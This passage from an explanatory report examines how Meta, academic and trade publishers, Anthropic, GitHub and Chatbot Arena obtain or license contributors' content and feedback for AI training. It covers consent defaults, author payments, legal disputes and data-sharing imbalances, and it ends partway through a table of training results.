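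Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported on the clause on 15 October after showing it to three legal experts. James Grimmelmann of Cornell Law School read it as clearly allowing Meta to train AI on news sites' content, possibly in competition with the publishers. He thought the wording on credentials would technically let Meta sign up as a fake user to get past a registration wall. Benjamin Sobel of the University of Wisconsin compared the arrangement to tying, in which a company makes customers accept one thing to get another.

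Meta said it had gathered language about crawling from several sets of terms into one place. A spokesperson wrote that the company wanted accurate information about products on other companies' websites to improve advertisements and recommendations on its own platforms, and was not trying to scrape news. Meta also said its use of crawlers was not changing. Publishers could still use robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that crawlers should stay out of.

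Both sides could be right, because the experts were describing what the contract permitted and Meta was describing its intentions. But the clause was far broader than Meta's stated purpose required, since a company collecting the price and description of a pair of shoes does not need permission to use any content from a newspaper's website.

Publishers reacted within a day. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a US trade group, called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal". The head of the Association of American Publishers argued that by asking for permission, Meta had implicitly admitted that it needed permission. But Meta may have asked as a precaution, which *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (Heer, 2026) suggests is the more likely motive. US courts have disagreed about whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, which needs no licence,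 so a contract granting permission would protect Meta if it lost that argument.

### What Meta withdrew and what remained

On 16 October, the day after Nieman Lab's report, Meta removed the word "train" and limited the use of collected content to its "advertising and business products". Manic (2026) points out in *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms* that the word "develop" stayed. Since training a model is one way to develop a product, removing "train" may have changed little. The new limit probably mattered more, because Meta would have found it harder to justify using the content in its general chatbot. The limit would not have excluded AI altogether, as Meta also sells generative AI tools to advertisers.

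Legal experts told Nieman Lab that the revised draft still allowed broad scraping and might override robots.txt, according to an excerpt in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026). On 23 October, Meta moved the start date to 20 November. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that Meta promised on 28 October not to change its policy without consulting the industry, then took down the draft and paused the changes indefinitely on 5 November.

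Southern (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that, despite the pause, the advertising terms already in force still let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for training.

| Terms | Whose websites | Permitted use | Status after 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Terms, March 2024 | None | No crawling clause | In force |
| Self-Serve Ad Terms, August 2025 | Advertisers' | Includes training | In force |
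| October 2026 draft, first version | Those linked to any business account | Includes training, for Meta's products generally | Replaced on 16 October |
| October 2026 draft, second version | Those linked to any business account | Advertising and business products; "train" removed | Paused |

Meta's account is only partly convincing in light of its older terms. The draft largely restated a permission that companies had already given if they bought advertisements, but the permission was new for a newspaper that had a Facebook page and never advertised. *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers* (Southern, 2026) describes the change as a widening of existing rights, which is fairer than calling it either a consolidation or a wholly new claim.

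None of this affected Meta's use of ordinary users' public posts. People in the EU and UK can still object to some uses of their information (Cole, 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause*).

Meta has since published a three-stage plan for consulting publishers. It expects to show a revised draft to publishers and regulators in early 2027 and has not set a new start date, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026).

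### Competition law and the publishers

Regulators and courts intervened mainly because of Meta's market power. On 28 October the Oslo District Court temporarily suspended the terms, according to *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026), published by the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL). MBL's members account for about 97% of the country's newspaper circulation. Its chair said the court had agreed that Meta was dominant in the relevant market and that the terms were unreasonable. *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the suspension lasts until a final ruling. A court in Brazil also issued a preliminary injunction.

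On 30 October the UK's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position by giving businesses no choice over the use of their content. It has not decided whether Meta broke the law. *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the CMA will gather evidence until January 2027 and that the inquiry covers the terms already in force as well as the paused draft. Meta could therefore end up with fewer rights than it had before it proposed the change.

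Competition law suits this kind of dispute because accepting the terms does not settle the matter. The law can take into account that a business may have clicked "agree" to avoid losing its customers. This matches the case in the hold-up model where contributors stay despite a certain loss because they have no alternative. MBL wants Meta to use journalism in AI products only under separate, voluntary and paid agreements, and not to disadvantage publishers who refuse.

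### Why a change can be lawful and still resented

Contributors often feel that a platform has taken something from them, but the law divides that something into parts and protects each one differently.

| Area of law | What it protects | Effect of broad terms that a contributor accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection (EU and UK) | Information about an identifiable person | The person keeps the rights to object and to erasure |
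| Copyright | Original text, images and other works | The platform can usually rely on the licence |
| Contract | Whatever the parties agreed | The terms normally decide the matter |
| US consumer protection | People misled or unfairly harmed by a business | Broad terms help unless they contradict an earlier promise |
| Competition | Customers of a dominant company | A term can be abusive even if customers accepted it |

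One contribution can fall under several of these. For a portrait on Instagram, the photographer normally owns the copyright, and the sitter has data-protection rights over their own likeness. The photographer can't sign away those rights by licensing the portrait to Instagram, and gains no claim to payment if the sitter objects.

Privacy law gives much less protection to a programming answer, because an explanation of how to sort a list usually isn't personal data, although the author's name is. A data-protection request might therefore make a site remove the name and leave the answer online. For the Stack Overflow contributors who wanted credit for their work, that would be worse than no change. They objected to the use of their writing, which copyright and contract govern, and they had licensed it in advance.

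A broad licence can permit a new use of data that many contributors would have refused had they known about it. This explains much of the gap between lawfulness and consent, because a court considers whether the permission was wide enough to cover the new use, while contributors consider whether they would have given it.

A finding that the platform acted lawfully may also make contributors less trusting, because they learn that the platform can do the same again. They can no longer hope, as they could with an unlawful change, that a regulator will reverse it and deter the next one. In the hold-up model, their estimate of the chance of an unwelcome later use (q) should then rise and stay high.

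### Whether people noticed, objected or left

By June 2024 Meta had sent more than two billion notifications and emails to people in Europe about its AI plans. It does not appear to have published how many people objected. A count would be hard to interpret, because people who did nothing may have been content, missed the notice, or given up on the form.

Many people do not read such notices. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this by asking 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% failed to notice that the terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. The students knew they were taking part in research and had little at stake, so they may have been more careless than usual, but most Facebook users are still unlikely to study privacy policies closely.

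The default setting therefore strongly affects how many people's posts Meta can use, even if users' opinions stay the same. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 users see a notice and a tenth of those act on it. With an opt-out, 40 people object and Meta can use the posts of the other 960, while with an opt-in, 40 people agree and Meta can use only theirs.

The limited evidence suggests that few users wanted the training. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, commissioned by noyb, only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI. noyb was campaigning against the plan, and survey answers are a poor guide to what people will do. Still, the figure is low enough that users' silence can't reasonably be taken as enthusiasm for the training.

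Some people who opposed the training did not understand how to object. In September 2024, more than 600,000 people shared a message on Instagram declaring that Meta did not have permission to use their data. The message had no legal effect, and Meta said that posting it did not count as an objection, so the data of anyone who did nothing more was still used for training.

Artists protesting against Meta's plans had an alternative in Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI-generated images. Cara grew from about 40,000 users to 650,000 in roughly a week around the start of June 2024, but it remained tiny compared with Instagram, which had two billion users. Artists could also join Cara without closing their Instagram accounts, and many needed Instagram's larger audience.

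Users could also respond less visibly by making their accounts private, which keeps their posts out of Meta's training. They would still count as active users and might post as often as before, but fewer posts would be public.

Meta resumed its AI-training plan in the UK in September 2024 and began training in the EU in May 2025. Researchers could measure the effect on public posting by using difference-in-differences to compare adults in the two places during the months between, when Meta's UK users faced the new use and its EU users did not. They would need data, which Meta has, on both the number of posts and switches to private accounts, and would need to allow for the publicity that had already reached both groups in 2024.

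The commercial terms can't supply evidence of this kind because they never took effect, but they do show how easily even professionals miss a change. Meta had published the draft online, and thousands of publishers had a direct interest in it. *Meta updates Terms of Service amid concerns around data scraping* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that one of the first people to raise the alarm was Stephen Beale, who runs a news site for steampunk enthusiasts. Most of the news industry learned of the clause from Nieman Lab, 15 days before it was due to take effect.

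## Academic and trade publishers: licensing authors' work with and without asking them

Book and journal publishers also sell AI companies access to other people's work. They have contracts with their authors and often pay them royalties, so they already have a way to ask permission and pass on part of the money. Some publishers did this, but others decided that their old contracts covered AI training and sold access without telling the authors. Many authors objected to this, but there is almost no evidence that they stopped publishing because of it.

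AI developers value these authors for their expertise as well as their books. AI models now answer most routine questions well, so developers recruit scholars and other specialists to write hard questions and grade the answers. In a small field, perhaps only a few hundred people can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. If publishers' deals made those people unwilling to work with AI companies, developers could not easily replace them.

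### Taylor & Francis: access sold under old contracts

Taylor & Francis, which owns Routledge, publishes more than 2,700 journals and 200,000 specialist books. In 2024 its parent company, Informa, gave Microsoft access to some of this material for an initial $10 million. According to Omnibus' *Academic publisher sells access to researchers' articles to Microsoft AI* (2024), many authors found out in July, after Ruth Alison Clemens, a literature scholar at Leiden University, wrote about the deal on X.

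Informa soon disclosed a second AI partner and expected to earn $75 million (£58 million) from such partnerships in 2024, according to The Bookseller's *Taylor & Francis set to make £58m from AI in 2024* (2024). That is about 8% of Taylor & Francis's 2024 revenue, a larger share than Reddit earns from data licensing. But the income is irregular. Informa called the 2024 level exceptional in its *2025 Full-Year Results* (2026), and signed no new one-off data contracts in the first half of 2026, according to its *2026 Half Year Results* (2026).

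Janet Salmons, a writer on research methods with three Routledge books, asked the publisher to leave them out of its AI licensing deals. *Routledge Sells Out Authors to AI* (Salmons, 2024) quotes the replies. An editor wrote that standard contracts did not let authors opt out of a particular use, and that licensing was part of a publisher's job of spreading authors' ideas. The books had already gone to both AI companies, and Salmons could not withdraw them.

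The editor may well have been right about the contracts. Eve (2024), a professor of literature, technology and publishing at Birkbeck, University of London, quotes a Routledge agreement that lets the publisher "distribute the Work in any format at any time". That wording does not limit distribution to human readers. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, argues in *AG Demands Prior Consent for AI Use of Academic and News Content* that AI training goes far beyond what anyone intended when drafting such agreements, and that publishers may not hold the necessary rights to every work they licensed. The editor and the Guild can both be right, because a broad licence can permit a use that its author never foresaw.

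Wiley, another large academic publisher, had earned $23 million from AI deals by August 2024 and expected another $21 million that financial year. It offered no opt-out and said it would pay authors according to their contracts, as Price (2024) noted in *Wiley Set To Earn $44M From AI Rights Deals*. Taylor & Francis took the same position, which leaves authors who write journal articles without pay with no obvious claim to a share.

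### Cambridge and HarperCollins: asking first

In May 2024, Cambridge University Press began emailing its book authors, asking each to sign an addendum to the contract for a particular book (email reproduced by the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, 2024). Authors who agreed would get 20% of the net revenue from AI licensing.

Cambridge University Press asked authors for permission to license their work for AI, although it did not think it had to. Ben Denne, who runs its academic books programme, said in Authors Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) that the existing clause on derivative works "technically does cover us". The press asked because nobody had known about this technology when they signed their contracts. It treated no reply as a refusal, and authors who declined could opt in later.

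HarperCollins, one of the largest trade publishers, made its offer in November 2024. An AI company would pay $5,000 for each of a selection of older non-fiction titles, split equally between author and publisher. The licence lasted three years and restricted what the company's models could output, according to The Bookseller's *HarperCollins signs contract with tech company to use limited number of titles*. HarperCollins did not name the buyer, but The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books* identified it as Microsoft. The same buyer had taken Taylor & Francis's books without their authors' permission, so whether authors were asked seems to have depended on the publisher.

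The Authors Guild was more pleased with the separate agreement than with the amount paid. By paying authors outside their original contracts, HarperCollins acknowledged that those contracts did not cover AI training. The Bookseller's *HarperCollins and AI* explains that the publisher also agreed not to count the money toward repaying authors' advances. Many authors would otherwise have received nothing, because a publisher normally keeps an author's royalties until they equal the advance.

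Other publishers have combined choice and payment differently. The Baltimore Banner reported that Johns Hopkins University Press gave authors until the end of August 2025 to opt out. Bloomsbury invited its academic and professional authors to opt in the same month, before it had a buyer for the licences (Hershberger (2025), in *Bloomsbury Explores AI Licensing*). Intellect, a small academic press, promised to ask authors but told them they would receive no direct royalties for training use.

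| Publisher | Choice offered to authors | Author's share |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor & Francis, 2024 | None | Royalties under existing contracts |
| Wiley, 2024 | None | Payment under existing contracts |
| Cambridge, from May 2024 | Opt-in | 20% of net revenue |
| HarperCollins, November 2024 | Opt-in | $2,500 a title |
| Johns Hopkins, 2025 | Opt-out | Under $100 a book, by one estimate |
| Bloomsbury, August 2025 | Opt-in | 20% royalty |
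| Intellect | Opt-in | No direct royalties |

The percentages are hard to compare with HarperCollins's flat fee because what they pay depends on the size of the deal. Denne said Cambridge would divide a training payment across the licensed titles and pay each author a royalty on their title's share. If a $5 million deal covered 20,000 books, each book would earn $250 and its author $50. Few people would change their minds about a book for $50, but HarperCollins's $2,500 could matter more, especially to someone with several eligible titles. Jia and colleagues found only one public figure for a contributor's payment in the 73 deals they collected, and it was also $2,500.

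### The cost of asking

Cambridge has about 45,000 books available. It set up a new workflow and a team to send out addenda and answer authors' questions. Its managing director, Mandy Hill, called this a "huge extra investment" in The Bookseller's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment writes to 20k authors for AI licensing*.

Asking also reduces the number of books a publisher can license. Cambridge needs agreement from every contracted author of a jointly written book, and Denne said a sizable number of titles were held up because co-authors disagreed. If 70% of authors said yes, independently of one another, the press could license 70% of books with one author, 49% of those with two and 34% of those with three. Co-authors probably make the same choice more often than this assumes, so the real loss should be smaller.

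For books with chapters by different people, Cambridge avoids part of this problem by asking only the editor, who decides on behalf of the contributors. Denne said that contacting all the contributors would be impossible and that they typically receive no royalties. Many scholars with a chapter in a Cambridge book therefore had no more direct say than authors at Taylor & Francis. For new books, the press now puts an AI clause in the contract and removes it if the author objects, which is closer to an opt-out.

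Wiley rejected individual choice partly for a strategic reason. AI developers argue that they can't be expected to license millions of works one at a time. In a statement quoted by The New Publishing Standard, a Wiley spokesman said that case-by-case choices would support this "specious claim that licensing is not scalable". But Cambridge reached tens of thousands of authors and still had enough books to license. Its experience suggests that asking authors takes a lot of work but is possible, at least for a publisher that keeps good records.

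Refusing permission may not keep a book out of AI training. Johns Hopkins told its authors that the major AI companies probably had their books already, from pirate sites, and that a contract would at least set some limits. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that its downloading of pirated copies was not. The judge also treated scanning a purchased print book as fair use, according to AAUP's *Intellectual Property and Brainpower Versus AI in Academic Publishing*. If other courts agree, a developer could buy one copy of a book, scan it and train on it even if the author had refused permission.

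### How many authors agreed, and on what conditions

Cambridge had contacted some 17,000 authors by January 2025, and a majority had opted in. In *Generative AI*, Cambridge University Press & Assessment later reported that it had consulted more than 40,000 authors, that most had agreed, and that it had signed a deal for part of its list. It did not give the percentage who agreed. In a passage excerpted by VIU Library, Hill said only a small minority had declined, but that count may leave out authors who never replied. HarperCollins does not appear to have published an acceptance rate.

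Even a bare majority is informative here, because authors were opted out unless they signed a contract. Those who signed did so before Cambridge had announced any buyer, so they were trusting the press to choose one.

The best survey comes from the MIT Press, which asked about 6,000 of its authors in late 2024 whether they would let it license their work. Just over 850 (14%) replied, so the results may over-represent people with strong views in either direction. *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (Brand, Carrera and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of the respondents were open to licensing under certain conditions and about 10% were undecided. Only 3% would accept use without consent, payment or credit, and another 3% would accept use without consent or payment if they were credited. If these groups don't overlap, about a third of respondents are left, most of them presumably opposed.

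Credit was the most widely supported condition. Many respondents wanted publishers to refuse any AI company that couldn't provide it. Denne also called attribution a "red line" and said some companies had told Cambridge that its demands were impossible to meet. As with Stack Overflow's answers, credit is feasible when a tool looks up a passage but rarely when a model has trained on it. Denne expected look-up tools to become the more important source of revenue. Cambridge's account of the deal it eventually signed doesn't mention attribution.

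Respondents disagreed widely about payment. Some expected pennies, while others proposed hundreds of thousands of dollars per book, far more than any publisher has offered. Many also wanted publishers to benefit, particularly to sustain mission-driven academic publishing. Time limits on licences give authors less control than they seem to. Denne said a training licence would typically run for two to five years, after which the developer would destroy the data set but keep the models it had already trained.

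At least one publisher refused a licensing deal because individual authors could not opt out. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) turned down an offer from JSTOR, a digital archive of journals, to license about 39 million words from its magazine and share the revenue 60–40. The association had little money at stake, since it estimated that a small publisher might get a thousandth of a penny per word, or about $390 for the whole archive.

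### Whether authors left

In July 2024, angry academics on social media called for a boycott of Routledge. Peter Dalsgaard, a professor at Aarhus University, told Omnibus that the deal was a major breach of trust and that he was considering whether to stop publishing with Taylor & Francis. Neither Dalsgaard nor Salmons reported withdrawing a manuscript or refusing to review one.

Dalsgaard also explained why a boycott would be difficult. Junior researchers need publications in prestigious journals to get jobs, so he could not ask them to give those journals up. As in the hold-up model, they stay because they have no good alternative. Senior scholars can leave with less risk to their careers, and they also have the most experience to offer as reviewers or judges of AI answers.

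The closest thing to a departure came in July 2025, when 30 series editors and board members resigned from Amsterdam University Press after it sold most of its English-language book programme to Taylor & Francis. Vinzenz Hediger, who helped write the resignation letter, listed the Microsoft deal among Taylor & Francis's "unethical practices" in Times Higher Education's *Editors stage mass resignation after academic publisher sold* (2025). But in the letter, which Steiner (2025) posted in *Sale of the Amsterdam University Press (AUP) film, media and communication list*, the signatories complain about profits and the failure to consult editors and do not mention AI. The deal may have added to their distrust of the buyer, but it was not the main reason they gave for resigning.

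Academic editors do resign together over other disputes. Retraction Watch, which reports on problems in scientific publishing, lists 57 mass resignations since 2015, 25 of them since the start of 2024. The reasons given include fees, pressure to publish more papers, and publishers overruling editors, but not AI licences. So editors can act together but haven't done so over AI deals, though the list would not include an author who quietly chose another publisher.

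Submissions haven't fallen either. Taylor & Francis received over 20% more open-access submissions in 2025, the year after its deals became public. Springer Nature reported submission growth of more than 30% across its journals (*Springer Nature's 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value*, 2026), and Elsevier's parent company, RELX, reported over 20% for the first half of 2025 (*First Half Results 2025 transcript*, 2025). These figures cover different periods and kinds of submission, so the gap between Taylor & Francis and Springer Nature is weak evidence that the deals reduced Taylor & Francis's submissions.

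Submission counts are also becoming a poor measure of goodwill. AI tools make papers quicker to write, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Filter, Not Funnel* links to an analysis that cites a surge in submissions in early 2026 as evidence of AI's growing strain on peer review. A publisher could receive more papers while experienced scholars review fewer of them. The counts also omit book proposals. The Bookseller described the Microsoft deal as a sale of book data, so book authors had the most reason to object.

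### Whether asking first protects supply

Cambridge's results show that many authors will agree to AI training if their publisher asks, but not that asking kept authors Cambridge would otherwise have lost, since there is no documented exodus from Taylor & Francis for comparison. The publishers also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of asking. Cambridge belongs to a university, while Informa answers to shareholders, and some academics already disliked its profits. HarperCollins deals with trade authors, who often have agents and expect to earn money from their books.

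Asking authors for permission can create objections. Every Cambridge author who opened the email learned about the plan, including people who would never have heard of a sale. In *Move over for AI*, published in the Dublin Review of Books, one critic of AI describes receiving the addendum as proof of how entrenched AI had become in academic publishing. But when a publisher asks even though it believes it doesn't have to, its authors have good reason to expect it to ask again, so they think unwelcome later uses are less likely. A publisher that stayed silent can't give its authors that reassurance once the news gets out.

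Researchers could test this with scholars who had published books with both Cambridge and Taylor & Francis before 2024. If asking matters, these scholars should have sent Cambridge a larger share of their later proposals than of their earlier ones. A second group, who had published with Cambridge and a publisher that made no AI deal, would show whether Cambridge was becoming more popular anyway. Academic books take years to write, so the study would need publishers' records of proposals and review requests, which would show a change well before their catalogues did.

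## Conversations and votes given to AI companies: Claude, GitHub Copilot and Chatbot Arena

People who use a chatbot or coding assistant give data directly to the AI company, whereas book authors' work reaches it through a publisher. This data is often closer to human feedback than a book or forum post is, because users ask questions, rate answers and correct mistakes. A record of their sessions shows where a model failed and what the person wanted instead.

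In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began training on individual customers' sessions unless they opted out. GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells the coding assistant Copilot, did the same in 2026. Both changes applied mainly to new sessions, not to an existing archive like Reddit's or Stack Overflow's. Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote on which of two AI answers is better, had shared data with AI companies since it was a university project. It then became a company worth $3.1 billion, and voting increased.

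### Claude: from opt-in to opt-out

Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), written for a project that records changes to online terms. On 28 August, Anthropic announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans, including programming sessions in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) described the change as giving users a choice. Users could refuse, but Anthropic had already set the option to "on", as Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* pointed out, so anyone who clicked through without reading agreed.

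Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window and had until 8 October to make it. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. This was much better notice than Reddit's users got, and better than an email that people could ignore.

The same setting controls how long Anthropic keeps a user's chats, which is up to five years if the user allows training and 30 days if they refuse. The company said it wanted the data to improve later models' skills, such as coding and reasoning, and to detect scams and abuse more accurately.

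### Whether the change reached old chats

Anthropic applied the new terms "only to new or resumed chats and coding sessions". A conversation that a user finished in 2024 and never reopened stayed under the old terms, so the change in use was not retroactive for most stored chats.

Resumed chats are a partial exception. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) says that the data the company may use includes the entire related conversation. If someone discussed an illness with Claude in March 2025 and added one question to the same chat in November with the training option on, Anthropic could apparently train on the March messages too, which few users would expect.

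Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that people can change the setting at any time. If they turn it off, the company stops using their new and stored chats in future training runs, but those chats stay in runs that have already started and in models it has already trained. Deleting a chat also keeps it out of future training, and Anthropic never trains on incognito chats. If its safety systems flag a conversation, the company may use it to improve those systems regardless of the user's setting.

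Because the change applied only from then on, users who disliked it could refuse before it affected anything they had already written. The hold-up problem is therefore weaker here than on Stack Overflow. But Anthropic had reversed a policy that some people had chosen Claude for, and they might reasonably expect it to change the terms again. In its July 2026 *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic repeated that users can control whether it trains on their conversations.

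### GitHub Copilot

On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced a similar change. From 24 April, it would train on sessions from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The data includes prompts, outputs, code snippets, file names, folder structure and user feedback, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. In Classmethod's *I checked the settings*, a Copilot user recalled that GitHub had until then clearly stated that it did not train on data from any of its plans.

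Many programmers keep their code in private repositories, which only they and people they invite can open. GitHub promised not to train on code stored there, but it may train on any part that passes through Copilot while someone is working on it. A programmer who asks Copilot to repair a function sends it the function, and over months of work a good part of a private project could reach GitHub this way.

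GitHub may share the data with its parent company, Microsoft, but not with outside AI developers for their own training. GitHub kept the settings of people who had already refused to let it use their data for product improvement. For everyone else, opting out stops collection "from that point forward". Users can ask GitHub to delete earlier data. Anthropic's opt-out promise is wider because it also covers chats the company has already stored.

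### Defaults elsewhere, and the exemption for businesses

Other large developers had similar defaults. In 2025 OpenAI trained on chats from ChatGPT's consumer plans unless users opted out. Google did the same with its chatbot, Gemini, and users who opted out through the main setting also lost their saved chat history. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review led by Jennifer King of Stanford University, compared the privacy policies of six leading US developers. According to a summary by Stanford (2025), all six feed users' inputs back into their models, and their documents are often too unclear for users to work out their rights. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that some of the six offered no way to opt out.

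A review of policies shows what companies allow themselves to do, which may be more than they actually do. A developer with hundreds of millions of users has far more chats than it needs and may train on only a small selection. But users can't see which chats it selects, so they have only the policy to rely on when deciding what to type.

Business customers mostly get different terms. Anthropic's change did not apply to its products for companies, governments and schools, or to access through its API. GitHub exempted Copilot Business and Enterprise. It also exempted students and teachers who get the Pro plan free, according to heise's *Only with opt-out*. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic let enterprise customers for its most capable models keep prompts and responses on their own servers.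 Companies can negotiate such terms because they have trade secrets to protect and can take a large contract elsewhere, while individuals have to find the option in a settings menu.

The exemption also affects whose judgments AI companies collect. Washington State University responded to GitHub's change by barring staff from using personal Copilot plans on its code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval (WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*). Employers with valuable code have good reason to do the same. The sessions left for training then come more from hobbyists, beginners and freelancers, and less from people doing specialised work in large organisations, although nobody has published figures for the difference.

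### How a session becomes a training signal

An AI company can learn from a session even if the user rates nothing. For example, a programmer might ask Copilot for a function that lists customers by date and accept the eight lines it suggests. The programmer then finds that the oldest customers come first and changes one line to reverse the order.

This gives the developer a realistic request and a sign of approval, since the programmer accepted the suggestion. It also provides a correction, because the edited function is a better answer to the same request. The developer can pair it with the original and treat it as the preferred version, much as if an annotator had compared the two. In a chat, a user who writes "no, I meant the other file" supplies a similar correction, though the developer has to work out what a good first answer would have been.

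GitHub had already tested this with Microsoft employees. Training on their sessions raised the share of suggestions that programmers accept, according to The Decoder. Acceptance is a rough measure of quality, because people also accept code with errors they haven't noticed. A model trained to raise acceptance learns to write code that looks right to a busy programmer. Such code usually is right, but when it isn't, its errors are the hardest to find later.

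Rating an answer can share more data than the person intends. When someone presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in Claude, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The company first removes the link to the person's account. It describes this separately from the general training setting, so rating one answer seems to share the whole conversation even if the user has refused training. Careful users who know this have a reason never to rate answers, and their ratings may well be the most useful.

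### What people do when they know they are training a model

Neither Anthropic nor GitHub appears to have published how many people opted out. As with Meta's objection form, a low figure would be weak evidence of what users want. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people taking an online survey whether they would like to hear about further health surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to be contacted, but 96% ended up agreeing when they had to tick a box to refuse. If chatbot users behave the same way, only 4% might opt out of training even though about half would not have opted in. Anthropic's pop-up made users look at the question, which should have weakened the effect, but the option was still preselected.

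People can also change their behavior when they know that a model will learn from it. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these participants changed their choices to teach the AI to be fair, even when the training would not benefit them. Many kept this up in a later session, after the researchers had told them that their choices no longer trained anything.

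These people did not contribute less, and they arguably took more care, but their choices no longer showed which offers they would normally have accepted. A developer who wants to know how people would like an AI to behave might prefer the altered answers, but they would mislead one who wants to predict ordinary behaviour. The experiments used a simple game with small sums, so they do not show whether people tell a chatbot less about their health or work once they know it may learn from the conversation.

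### Chatbot Arena: from research project to company

Visitors to Chatbot Arena know that they are giving feedback. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also used for reward models. Visitors get free use of many models, including some that normally cost money, and AI companies get a ranking that the press and investors follow closely.

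Chatbot Arena released some of its data openly. One published set has 33,000 conversations, a later one has 100,000 with people's preferences, and another lists the outcomes of 1.9 million comparisons without the prompts. An academic team or a small company could train on the same public votes as a large company.

The project became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. It raised $100 million in May 2025 at a valuation of $600 million, according to Bridge Middle East's *LMArena Reaches $1.7B Valuation Following $150M Series A Round*. In September it began selling AI developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform, based on its users' votes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 these sales were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The company raised another $200 million in October 2026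 at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026)).

Voters had been helping a university rank models. Their task stayed the same when the company became the owner, but their votes now also contributed to a product that it sold to the developers of those models.

### What Arena told its voters

Arena warned visitors that it could disclose their conversations to the AI companies concerned, and to the public to support research, according to There's AI For That's *How does LMArena compare AI models?* Its assurances about privacy were less clear. An earlier version of LMArena's FAQ promised that shared data was "always anonymous and never linked to you". Meanwhile, LMArena's *Privacy Policy* said that outside AI companies may use personal information that people share, to provide the service "and for other purposes".

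Both statements can be true if "anonymous" refers to the account. Arena can remove a voter's name from a record, but if the voter pasted in a job application, the text still identifies them. Arena now describes its privacy protections more carefully, referring to "aggregated, de-identified, and/or anonymized data" and recommending that users leave sensitive information out of prompts.

### Which companies received the data

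Large AI companies received much more of the volunteers' data than anyone else. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. It estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit groups such as the Allen Institute for AI and Stanford.

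The difference came partly from how the site works. When a visitor types a prompt, Arena sends it to two models. A developer that runs its own model on its own servers sees every prompt the model gets. If another company hosts the model, its developer may have only the public data, or may have to ask Arena for a sample of 20% of the comparisons involving it. That sample includes people's preferences, which developers don't get just by hosting the model themselves.

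Arena also showed some models more often than others. The highest observed share of a day's comparisons for a single model was 34% for Google and OpenAI, and 3.3% for Reka, a small developer. Developers could collect even more prompts by entering several unreleased versions of a model under false names. Meta tested 27 such versions before it released Llama 4. When the researchers entered three versions of a model instead of one, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

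Prompts are valuable to developers because some of them recur. Of the prompts the researchers received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with a large sample of one month's prompts therefore knows part of the next month's test.

Most of the study's lead researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models are on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of those models less often than competing models. They disclose this, and anyone can check much of their evidence against public records, but Cohere would gain from several of the reforms they propose.

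### How much the data helps in training

To measure the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They gave each copy 500 difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a test made from Arena users' prompts, and compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size. They also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

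| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

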